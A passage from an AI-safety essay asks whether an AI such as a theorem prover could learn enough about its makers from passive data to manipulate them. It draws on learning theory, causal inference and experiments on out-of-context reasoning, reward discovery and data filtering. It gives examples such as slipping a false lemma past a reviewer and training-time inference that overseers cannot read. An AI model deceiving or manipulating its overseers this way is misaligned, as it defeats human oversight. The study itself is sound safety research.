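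The contrast is stark because the example sets the ratio at exactly 1. If each item favored "examples" by 1.001 to 1, 10,000 independent items would produce odds of about 22,000 to 1, which is why Yudkowsky insisted on a correlation of exactly zero. But the prover can use such a small correlation only if it knows the direction. Makers whose readers like examples might collect slightly more number theory, or slightly less. If the prover finds both equally plausible, an excess of number theory is no evidence about the reader.

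### Absent and costly information

A learner can fail because its data don't contain the answer, or because extracting the answer takes too much computation. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, explain the difference using two kinds of secret code. Alice and Bob want to exchange messages while Eve listens in.

With a *one-time pad*, Alice and Bob meet beforehand and write down a long shared list of random bits. To send a message bit, Bob uses the next bit on the list. If the list bit is 0, he sends the message bit unchanged, and if it is 1, he flips the message bit first. Eve hears 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the message is, so her likelihood ratio is exactly 1, as it was for the prover and its reader, and unlimited computing time wouldn't help her.

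With *public-key cryptography*, Alice publishes a function *f* that anyone can compute but that is hard to reverse without a secret she keeps. Bob sends *f*(*x*) in place of his message *x*. Eve can compute *f*(*x*) for any *x* she chooses, so she can make as many solved examples as she wants. With enough time, she could try every possible message until the result matched what Bob sent. What she sees is therefore enough to determine his message, but no known method would recover a long message from it in a reasonable time.

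More intelligence or computing power helps only when the information is present but hard to extract. The prover's ignorance of its reader is like an eavesdropper's ignorance of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, because what each of them sees doesn't contain the missing information. A formal statement that included all of a language model's parameters would be more like a public-key message, since it would contain a great deal about people in a form that is very hard to use. A superintelligence may well be able to learn about its reader from such a statement but not from the ordinary theorems around it.

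### Seeing and doing

To manipulate someone, a system needs to know what its actions would cause. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a very general limit on learning about causes from observation. It builds on work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions into three layers. Layer 1 questions are about seeing, such as how likely a patient is to survive, given that she took a certain drug. Layer 2 questions are about doing, such as how likely she would be to survive if someone gave her the drug. Layer 3 questions are about imagining, such as whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived if she had taken it.

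Pearl writes the layer 1 quantity as P(*y* | *x*) and the layer 2 quantity as P(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that someone sets *x* from outside. An actionable model belongs to layer 2.

The two quantities can lead to opposite conclusions. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, so the drug appears to help. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did.

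The *causal hierarchy theorem* generalizes this. It concerns structural causal models, which specify the mechanisms that set each variable in a system and the probabilities of outside influences. For almost every such model, data from one layer are not enough to answer some questions at higher layers. For seeing and doing, this is true of every model. There is always another model that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention, so no amount of observational data or computation can tell the two apart.

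Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, separate coin flips decide whether a patient gets a treatment and whether he recovers, so the treatment does nothing. The other world has four equally common kinds of patient:

- Some get the treatment and recover.
- Some get the treatment and don't recover.
- Some recover without it.
- Some go without it and don't recover, but would have recovered with it.

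Medical records from the two worlds look the same, with each combination of treatment and outcome occurring in a quarter of patients. But treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at one half in the world of coin flips and raise it to three quarters in the other. The benefit doesn't show up in the records because the only patients the treatment would save in that world never get it.

A reasoner could bet on the world of coin flips because it is simpler, and that bet would often be right. But the records are equally likely in both worlds, so seeing them would not change the reasoner's initial odds.

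### When observation is enough

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible in general. The theorem allows for every model that fits the data, whereas scientists rule out many of these models in advance. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say the field requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that researchers sometimes justify such assumptions with background or expert knowledge.

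One useful assumption is a *causal graph*, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Suppose an analyst of the drug data knows that doctors chose whom to treat by blood pressure alone, apart from some random variation. She can then compare patients with the same blood pressure. In the example, everyone with high blood pressure survives with the drug and 70% survive without it. Among the other patients, about 2% survive with it and 31% without. High blood pressure affects 24% of patients. By weighting the two groups by size, the analyst gets the correct survival rates without treating anyone: 25% if everyone takes the drug and 40% if nobody does.

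She could do this because she knew how the doctors made their decisions. The theorem prover would need similar knowledge of how its makers choose problems and respond to results, which is much of what it is trying to find out.

Another common assumption is *faithfulness*, which means that two variables are never unrelated in the data merely because causal influences cancel out exactly. It rules out the world with four kinds of patient, where the treatment works but the records show no relation between treatment and recovery. With faithfulness, a learner can often recover parts of a causal graph from observation. The assumption is less safe when people regulate one of the variables. For instance, if the makers keep the prover's success rate at about half by giving it harder problems as it improves, the record would wrongly suggest that difficulty has no effect on success.

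*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to coarser descriptions of a system, where data from a lower layer still almost never determine the answers to questions at a higher one. The prover therefore can't avoid this limit by, for example, treating a laboratory as a single agent and ignoring the people in it.

The prover also has less to work with than the drug analyst, whose data record treatments and outcomes. A list of theorems records neither actions toward the makers nor their reactions. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) studies electronic health records, which mix facts about patients' bodies with traces of how clinicians cared for them. It identifies conditions under which the records can't be used to separate the two, even for layer 1 questions, which concern only correlations. A collection of theorems similarly mixes the structure of mathematics with the habits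 of whoever chose them, which is another reason a surplus of theorems about primes is hard to interpret.

### Predicting people without knowing what they want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's behavior alone doesn't reveal what they want, which a system might seem to need to work out before it could manipulate them. The paper describes a person by a *reward function*, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her *policy*, which is what she does in each situation.

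Many combinations of a reward function (what an agent wants) and a planner (how it turns wants into actions) produce the same policy. If a reviewer accepts every lemma labelled "routine", she may want correct proofs but be careless, or she may want to get home and be acting optimally to do so. Any reward function fits her behavior if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. An AI that tries to serve her from her behavior alone can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

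When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the reviewer wants nothing and simply acts as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational. A third is that she hates everything she does and is perfectly irrational. Each takes barely longer to state than the behavior itself, while a sensible account of her goals and biases takes longer. Reversing both her goals in the sensible account and how she acts on them gives another explanation that is about as simple as that account, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

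To avoid such conclusions, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it can't get from the behavior. Part of the argument is only semi-formal, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

The result is a serious problem for an AI that is supposed to help people, but less so for a manipulator, which needs to predict behavior more than it needs to know true preferences. The proof assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy and can predict her perfectly, so a manipulator in that position already has its actionable model. It could get a false lemma past the reviewer by labelling it "routine", without needing to know whether she was careless or in a hurry.

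Knowing someone's goals matters more when the observer has seen them in only a few situations. Suppose a colleague warns the reviewer that some false lemmas got through. If she wants correct proofs, she will probably slow down, but if she wants to get home, she may not. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a reward function is usually a shorter and more robust description than a policy, and that researchers often prefer it for predicting behavior in new environments. A manipulator that misjudges her goals may therefore mispredict her response to the warning, but it could correct the mistake by watching what she does.

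In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use their framework to define manipulation as pushing someone toward situations where their behavior serves their own goals very badly. On that definition, an AI trying to avoid manipulating the reviewer would have to know her goals, but an AI that didn't care could manipulate her without knowing them.

### Learning from examples and learning by asking

Information that is hard to extract from a given set of examples can be much easier to get by asking questions. The clearest results concern *finite automata*, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between states, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly the strings that contain an even number of 1s. In a very crude model of a person,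 the string could be a series of messages, and acceptance could be her agreement to a request.

Suppose first that a learner has only a fixed list of strings, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with such a list is NP-complete. This means that no fast general method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later proved that, assuming no fast randomized method exists for NP-complete problems, learning remains hard even if the learner may answer with a much larger automaton, whose size can be any fixed power of the size of the one being learned.

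Both results require the learner to express its answer as an automaton, and a learner might do better with some other kind of description. Kearns and Valiant remove this restriction by allowing any prediction rule that is quick to apply. They build encryption into the automata, so that predicting which strings an automaton accepts amounts to breaking a code. A learner that could always do this quickly, even if only slightly better than by guessing, could break RSA, a widely used public-key system, and factor certain very large numbers. Their result therefore assumes that these problems are hard, which is widely believed but unproven.

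Angluin (1987) proved in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* that a learner can identify any finite automaton exactly if it can ask a teacher two kinds of question. Worrell (2017) describes both in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*. In a *membership query*, the learner picks a string and the teacher says whether the automaton accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a string that the proposed automaton gets wrong. The number of questions grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples, so it stays manageable for fairly large automata.

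Angluin's method tells an automaton's states apart by adding the same ending to two strings. If the teacher gives different answers, the two original strings must have left the automaton in different states. The learner sorts its strings this way until it can propose a full automaton. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher's counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed. Because the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, it can seek out comparisons that a fixed list might not contain.

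The contrast between the two settings is limited evidence about people, because the results for fixed lists concern the worst case, in which a method has to work for every automaton and every way of drawing the examples. Some of those automata are effectively ciphers. A reviewer's habits aren't designed to be hard to work out, and many may be easy to learn from examples.

Angluin's learner also has an unusually helpful teacher. A membership query is much like probing a person, but a manipulator's target won't check the manipulator's model of her and point out a mistake, as the teacher does when answering an equivalence query. Without equivalence queries, the learner can never be certain its model is right, because infinitely many automata fit any finite set of answers. It can instead test its model against random examples and accept one that is approximately right, but it may then miss rare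 behavior. A lock that opens for only one combination of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and each wrong guess rules out only that one. If a person reacted in a special way to one rare series of messages, probing would be about as slow to discover it.

Each of Angluin's queries also starts the automaton afresh, but a person remembers what a manipulator has already tried. Later algorithms can work without resets by using input sequences whose outputs reveal the machine's current state. They still assume that the machine's rules stay fixed, whereas a person who notices a pattern in the questions may start answering differently.

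### Routes around the limits

By the causal hierarchy theorem, answering a question at one layer requires knowledge from that layer or above. That knowledge can come from interventions by someone or something else, so passive evidence that contains their results can support an actionable model.

In a *natural experiment*, an accident or an arbitrary rule makes the change that an experimenter would otherwise make. A randomized trial shows what a drug does because a coin flip, unrelated to anything else about the patients, decides who gets it. Something similar might happen by chance in the prover's data. Suppose a fault in the proof checker, not caused by the prover, makes it accept false proofs of one kind for a week, and the next batches of problems contain many statements designed to catch that error. The prover might then learn something about how its makers react to a burst of false proofs,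 but only if it noticed the fault and connected it with the new problems. Even then, it would have seen only one reaction to one kind of event.

A learner can infer causal relations without being told which events in its data were interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, cite work by Faria and colleagues in which a neural network did this.

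Written records of other people's experiments, such as sales manuals, are a much richer source of layer 2 information. Researchers disagree about how well language models use these records. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Kıcıman and colleagues consider language models useful as a source of prior beliefs about causes, while Willig and colleagues argue that the models merely "recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and won't generalize from it.

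Recitation might be enough for some manipulation. A system that has read that customers buy more when a salesman mentions a deadline can use the trick without understanding why it works, as long as the report is accurate and the new target resembles the old ones. But such records mostly provide population knowledge, and only about things somebody tried and wrote down. They may also mislead, since a sales manual is more likely to include the pitches that worked.

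Lampinen and colleagues investigate whether a passive learner might pick up the skill of experimenting and use it later. In their formal argument, the learner is given data from an expert who faces many different systems of causes. In each system, the expert changes every variable in turn to see what it affects, then uses the results to reach a goal. Changing each variable is a fixed routine, so the learner can copy it on a system it has never seen. The routine gives the learner all the information it needs to choose well, and it can then reach the goal if it has also learned from the expert how to use such results.

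To test this, the researchers generated small systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links each time. An AI agent learned only by imitating records of an expert, and in those records D never affected E, even indirectly. The agent then acted for itself on systems where E depended most strongly on D. It discovered the new link by experimenting, used it to raise E, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value before.

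In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered at a time, and a cue indicated which. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations absent from its training data. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. When its prompt included a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply similar strategies to new cases. Explanations also helped other learners, even when the training data alone didn't show which of two features mattered.

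The agent learned passively, but from records full of the expert's interventions, and it had to intervene itself when it met a new system. Follow-up tests confirmed that just observing the new system wasn't enough. The tasks were also simple, with a few clearly separated variables and an unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations. In earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues on a related causal task, plain imitation did poorly, and a more elaborate method did somewhat better only when the researchers forced it to explore.

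These results matter for Hubinger's STEM AI, which would learn from science without learning about people. Physics and chemistry papers contain many records of researchers varying one thing at a time and watching what changes. Removing people from the data would leave those examples in, so a STEM AI that later encountered a reviewer might know nothing about her but still be good at learning about her by experimenting. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test whether skill at experimenting on variables carries over to people.

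## Experiments on what models infer from indirect evidence

Assumptions and background knowledge can let a learner infer more than it could from observation alone, and experimenters can measure how much they let real systems infer from indirect evidence.

### An unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents a way for a machine to learn what someone wants from a single snapshot of the world. In one example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break anything. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she probably cares about it.

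The robot sees the current state of the room, *s*₀, and nothing of what Alice did to produce it. The algorithm considers different weights θ that she might give to broken vases, carpets and each of the doors. For any θ, the probability of the present state is the sum of the probabilities of every history τ that would have ended there:

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

The algorithm then looks for the weights that best explain the state of the room. It assumes that Alice acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always chooses the best action when a lot is at stake.

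An undisturbed object can be evidence of what someone cares about. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Alice would break the vase on one crossing in ten if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. An intact vase then favors "cares" by only 1.1 to 1 after one crossing, but by 1 / 0.9⁵⁰, or about 194 to 1, after 50. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it survives whether or not she cares, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long she has lived there.

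The researchers tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds. The robot walked around the vase. It kept off a toy train's track without treating the train's movement as a problem. When it saw two apples in a basket that had started out empty, it inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, so it picked apples. It broke the vase when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot did better in that case when the researchers didn't tell it where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she would have walked past the vase.

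The robot also needs a rough estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes she has taken only a step or two, almost any goal fits her behavior. If it assumes she has taken 100 steps and collected only two apples, it infers that she doesn't much like apples.

The researchers gave the robot the exact rules of its world and a hand-written list of features that Alice might care about. They call these assumptions unrealistic but necessary when the robot sees only one state, since otherwise it could hardly tell which features of the room Alice had caused. They also gave the robot the rule by which Alice turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't get this sort of assumption from behavior. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) relaxes that rule to allow for false beliefs and strong temptations, and finds that a few observed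 actions often fit several sets of preferences. Human judges who saw the same actions offered a similar range of explanations. Similarly, Alice may avoid the vase because she loves it or because she wrongly believes it is full of water.

The robot learns something about one person's wants, which is more specific than level 3, but it can predict her behavior only because the researchers told it how she behaves. The theorem prover's stock of theorems was also left behind by people, and the prover may know the mathematics thoroughly, but it doesn't know what else its makers could have collected or how long they spent collecting. If the stock contains no topology, the makers may have avoided the subject or never considered it, just as Alice may have avoided the vase in the corner or never come near it.

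### Stated facts and scattered hints

Language models get their background knowledge from *pretraining*, the long first stage of training in which they learn to predict text. Researchers can then *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a smaller set of documents. They test what it learned from the documents by asking it questions without showing it the documents again.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model could act on facts it had seen only as descriptions in its training documents. They invented seven chatbots and described each one in statements such as "Pangolin answers in German". The documents contained no examples of Pangolin's German answers. The model then had to answer an ordinary English question as Pangolin.

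When the researchers fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot description, it did the right task at most 6% of the time. It scored 2% without fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, it reached 17%. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine a document about the company with one about the chatbot, and the best score was 9%. Even small models could recite the descriptions when asked, so most of the difficulty was in acting on them.

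The same researchers also tested documents in which two invented news outlets gave conflicting accounts of each chatbot. Other documents in the set supported one outlet's account more often. When the more reliable outlet was right 75% of the time, the model repeated that outlet's account of new chatbots 92% of the time. A system that read conflicting reports about its makers might similarly learn which ones to trust, if it had some other way to check them.

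Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, went further and left the fact itself out of the training data. They gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and generated 25,225 short documents, most of which stated the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. They added random errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances and rounded the results. No document said that City 50337 was Paris. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked which of five dishes people eat in the hidden city's country, with the other four dishes coming from neighboring countries, it assigned 57% probability to the right one, compared with 20% for guessing.

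The documents contain more than enough information to locate the city, since distances from three known places usually fix a point on the globe. The distances contain nothing about food, but once the model had the location, it could draw on what it had learned about France. Someone who knew only these distances could work out where City 50337 lay relative to Sydney and Santiago, but not what its inhabitants ate.

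The same mechanism could turn a rough inference about people into a usable model of them. If a language model concluded from scattered hints that tired graduate students were grading its answers, it could use whatever it had read about tired people, students and grading. The theorem prover could make the same inference but would gain very little, because it has no such knowledge to draw on.

The model in the city experiment also had help from an instruction, included with every document, which said that a GPS company had given ID numbers to cities around the world. The model therefore knew that each number stood for a real city. Its background knowledge sometimes misled it. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model thought it was Istanbul, even when the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities, so they used very well-known cities in the main experiment.

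In other tasks, the model had to infer rules or probabilities:

- *Functions.* GPT-3.5 saw inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions under meaningless names. It could often write out a definition of the function, including less familiar ones such as *x* + 883, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.
- *Coins.* Each document recorded one flip. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. All the models said 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin said it with more confidence. From this difference alone, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.
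- *Unnamed mixtures.* Each document used one of two functions, with no name or other sign that there were two. GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than chance would predict, but still did badly.

The mixture task is closest to the theorem prover's position, because the model gets no hint that there is something to find. It was also among the least reliable.

Putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning, at least when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. So the models probably made these inferences during training, which leaves no written reasoning for an overseer to read. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with anything important for safety. However, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and developers have since built far stronger models, so the failures are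 weak evidence of what current systems can do. The hidden facts were about places, coins and arithmetic, so none of the tasks required a model to learn how anyone responds to anything. The closest equivalents among facts about makers would be the general traits of level 3.

### A hidden bonus

A third experiment by Berglund and colleagues gave a model something to gain from its documents. The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that outputs with higher scores become more likely. The prompt asked in English for a film review by Pangolin, and a program scored each review *y* as follows:

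R(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 × German(*y*)

The first term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is. The second is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. A model could score about ten times as high by switching to German as by writing the most positive review in English, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned some copies of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on descriptions of all the chatbots, and other copies on the same documents without Pangolin's descriptions. The copies trained without Pangolin's descriptions learned to write increasingly positive reviews but never discovered the bonus, and their score leveled off at about 0.95. The copies trained with them answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their average score reached 9.16.

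Passive evidence clearly caused the difference between the two groups, since their documents differed by less than 10%. The documents never mentioned the scoring program. They described a chatbot's habit of writing in German, which the program happened to reward. They probably helped mainly by getting the model to try German at all. A model that writes one review in a million in German will need about a million attempts to find the bonus, while one that writes one in five in German will need about five. The reward then taught the model that German earned the bonus. After that, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so it was no longer relying on what it had read.

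The model ended up able to predict, in effect, how its grader would respond to a particular action. It got there through a hint from its reading followed by trial and error, and the grader was a short formula with no human judgment in it. Reading alone did not give it an actionable model. The result does suggest that a filter that misses a few documents could matter a great deal if the system later gets to act and receive scores. (How much reward from real users can teach a model without any such documents is a separate matter.)

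### Reading people from what they write

Language models can infer personal details about people from their ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. The models saw the comments but not the names of the subforums where they were posted. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex, at about 98%, and worst on income, at 62.5%.

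The researchers determined the correct answers by reading the profiles with the subforum names visible, using a search engine for the harder cases. "Right" therefore means that GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, who might have been mistaken about the user. The agreement is still impressive, since the readers had more information than GPT-4.

In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection on the way to work. GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, because drivers there use this maneuver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one commenter in 500 lives in Melbourne and that people there are 5,000 times as likely as others to mention a hook turn. The comment then moves the odds from about 500 to 1 against Melbourne to 10 to 1 in favor. The factor of 5,000 comes entirely from background knowledge, so a system that had never read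 about Melbourne's roads would have no reason to favor one city over another, however well it reasoned.

It is hard to measure how much of the 85.5% depends on this kind of knowledge, because Staab and colleagues had no model without that knowledge to compare. They checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found almost no sign of it beyond a few common links and quotations. GPT-4 therefore inferred facts about strangers using general knowledge about people and places.

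Some of the cases that the human readers found difficult mainly required reasoning, while others required a fact that the readers had to look up, such as where people drink a certain local drink. GPT-4 did slightly better on the cases that required a fact, scoring about 84% against 78% on the reasoning cases. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at 66% and the 7-billion version at 51%, but larger models tend both to know more and to reason better, so this comparison doesn't show whether knowledge or reasoning made the difference. It seems likely that nearly all the inferences needed some population knowledge and that many needed little else.

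Removing the obvious clues only partly prevented these inferences. After a commercial tool deleted places, names, dates, organizations and numbers from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool reduced accuracy most where users had stated the fact outright. Where the readers had rated the inference hardest, accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points, because regional phrases and other indirect clues remained.

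The researchers also simulated a chatbot that tries to extract personal details through friendly conversation. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were told not to reveal anything private. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses about location, age and sex were right 59.2% of the time. This is lower than the figure for reading, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the simulated users were based on some of the hardest examples from the forum and were trying to withhold the information.

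Inferring a person's age or home town doesn't directly show how that person would react to a request, so GPT-4 hadn't reached level 5 in this experiment. But a model that knows how different kinds of people tend to react could use such a trait to help predict that person's reaction.

Mathematics contains similar clues. French textbooks often write the open interval between *a* and *b* as ]*a*, *b*[, while American ones write (*a*, *b*). A language model could use the first notation to guess where an author went to school, and then guess at the author's habits. A theorem prover with no information about France couldn't draw those inferences from the brackets. Writing the mathematics in a common formal language would remove this clue, but the author's choice of theorems would remain.

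### Knowledge that stayed missing

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give evidence that leaving a subject out of the training data can keep a model from learning much about it. They wanted language models that knew little about the biology relevant to dangerous pathogens, so they trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For some of the models, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialized vocabulary. This strict filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

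The test used questions that experts had written about the removed subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice version, so the researchers also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On 1,076 questions in this second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge. Fine-tuning them on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although the same fine-tuning quickly undid a rival safeguard that suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it.

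The models were trained on plenty of other science but did not reconstruct what the filter removed. This is evidence about inference only to the extent that the remaining text determined the answers. Many of the questions concern particular findings, such as which mutations researchers observed in a certain virus. Nobody could derive such a finding from general biology, so the information was probably absent, not just hard to extract. City 50337 was different because its identity followed from the documents that remained. The filtered models were also fairly small and had no chance to work through a problem at length, so the filtering experiment is weak evidence about facts that a strong reasoner could deduce with effort.

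Facts about how people respond are probably more like the mutations. One has to observe reviewers to learn that they skim the middle of a long proof. But information about people would be harder to filter out than information about pathogens. Dangerous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, and O'Brien and colleagues could accept losing whole documents that used it. Traces of human judgment appear in almost everything people write, including physics papers that explain why an earlier team's result was hard to believe. A developer who wanted to build Hubinger's STEM AI would have to keep those papers or lose a lot of physics.

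A further test showed how easily a model can make up for knowledge filtered out of its training data. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, even though they had never learned the subject. A STEM AI with similar general abilities might likewise be able to use a page on office politics as soon as it read it, so its developers would need to control what it reads both during and after training.

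The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant. Further training on this text often raised their scores instead. The text should not have contained correct facts, and the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the test. If so, the scores rose because the models got better at guessing, not because they knew more biology. A developer who used multiple-choice questions to test what a system knows about people could be misled in the same way.

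### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers filter training data by date to exclude anything written after a chosen year. Economists and historians want models trained this way because an ordinary language model's "prediction" of a past event may just repeat its training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists several others. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs at various dates between 1913 and 1946.

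TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, is the largest model in that list trained only on text from before 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books, and measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025. TypewriterLM and similar models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs than to those of earlier events, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

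This test checks that later knowledge has stayed out of a model. It doesn't measure whether the model can work out what happened next, though leaked knowledge and inference are difficult to tell apart. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model from another team, correctly names the American president in 1936. They think later text got into its training data, and they are probably right. But Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, and a shrewd reader of that year's newspapers might have guessed that he would become president. Researchers would have to be very sure that the training data contained no later text before counting a correct answer as inference.

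TypewriterLM is much too weak to settle any part of the argument over the falling apple, even though its training data ends two years before Einstein completed general relativity. It gets 28% right on a standard set of harder school science questions, most of which have four options. If it failed to deduce relativity, that would be almost no evidence about what a superintelligence could deduce.

Evidence on how well models predict text across time is discouraging for passive inference, though it comes from older models. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger doesn't fix this alone.

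Scans of old books also carry traces of the people who turned them into training data. Luo and colleagues found library stamps, catalog numbers and notes from donors in the scans and tried to remove them. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". A model that could reason about its own situation might conclude from this leaked phrase that somebody had collected and processed its books, which would take it to level 1 and perhaps level 2. But it couldn't learn from the phrase how anyone at Google would react to what it wrote.

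A model trained on text up to 1913 could still learn nearly everything a manipulator would want to know about people in general. TypewriterLM's developers withheld a century of events, but its data include novels, parliamentary debates and the proceedings of a London criminal court, which show people persuading, lying and getting caught. Like the inhabitants of Cannell's simbox, the model could know a good deal about how people behave without knowing that it has makers.

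### Learners without human text

Every language model in these experiments, including those trained on filtered data, was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the experiments can't show what a system would infer if it started without a model of humans. Shah's robot wasn't trained on any text, but its designers had built in a theory of how Alice acts.

The closest case to a learner without that advantage is an agent that learns by acting and receiving rewards. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that such agents learn to represent human preferences inside their neural networks when their environment contains real or simulated people, but not otherwise. The paper suggests that an agent in the real world would probably have to learn about human preferences to reach its own goals, much as people have to understand one another to reach theirs.

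Agents in a world without people unsurprisingly learn nothing about people, since they have no evidence about them and no use for it. The theorem prover's case is less clear, because people chose everything in its world, even though that world contains no people either.

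## Game-playing systems trained without data from people

Researchers can train a game-playing system in a world much like the theorem prover's, with rules that people wrote but no people in it, and then give it a human partner. In *self-play*, a system learns a game by playing copies of itself, starting with random moves and improving through reinforcement learning. It never sees a human game, yet it can become stronger than any human player. If such a system does badly with people, it probably isn't because it lacks skill, and researchers can add human data to see what difference it makes.

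### Why opponents are easier than partners

Self-play has had its most famous successes in two-player *zero-sum* games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If *p* and *q* are the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and *u* is the first player's average score, then

max_*p* min_*q* *u*(*p*, *q*) = min_*q* max_*p* *u*(*p*, *q*) = *v*

The number *v* is the value of the game. A strategy that attains the maximum on the left earns at least *v* on average against any opponent. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, breaks even on average against anyone. When both players use such strategies, they are in *equilibrium*, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A system can search for an equilibrium through self-play without any information about its future opponents.

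*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to compare playing against a human with playing alongside one. In each, an AI goes left or right, and then a human does. In the competitive game, the AI goes right, expecting the human's best reply to leave it with 3 points. If the human makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players want a high score, and the AI goes left because the best reply would earn them 8. If the human makes a mistake there, they get 1, the worst result in the game.

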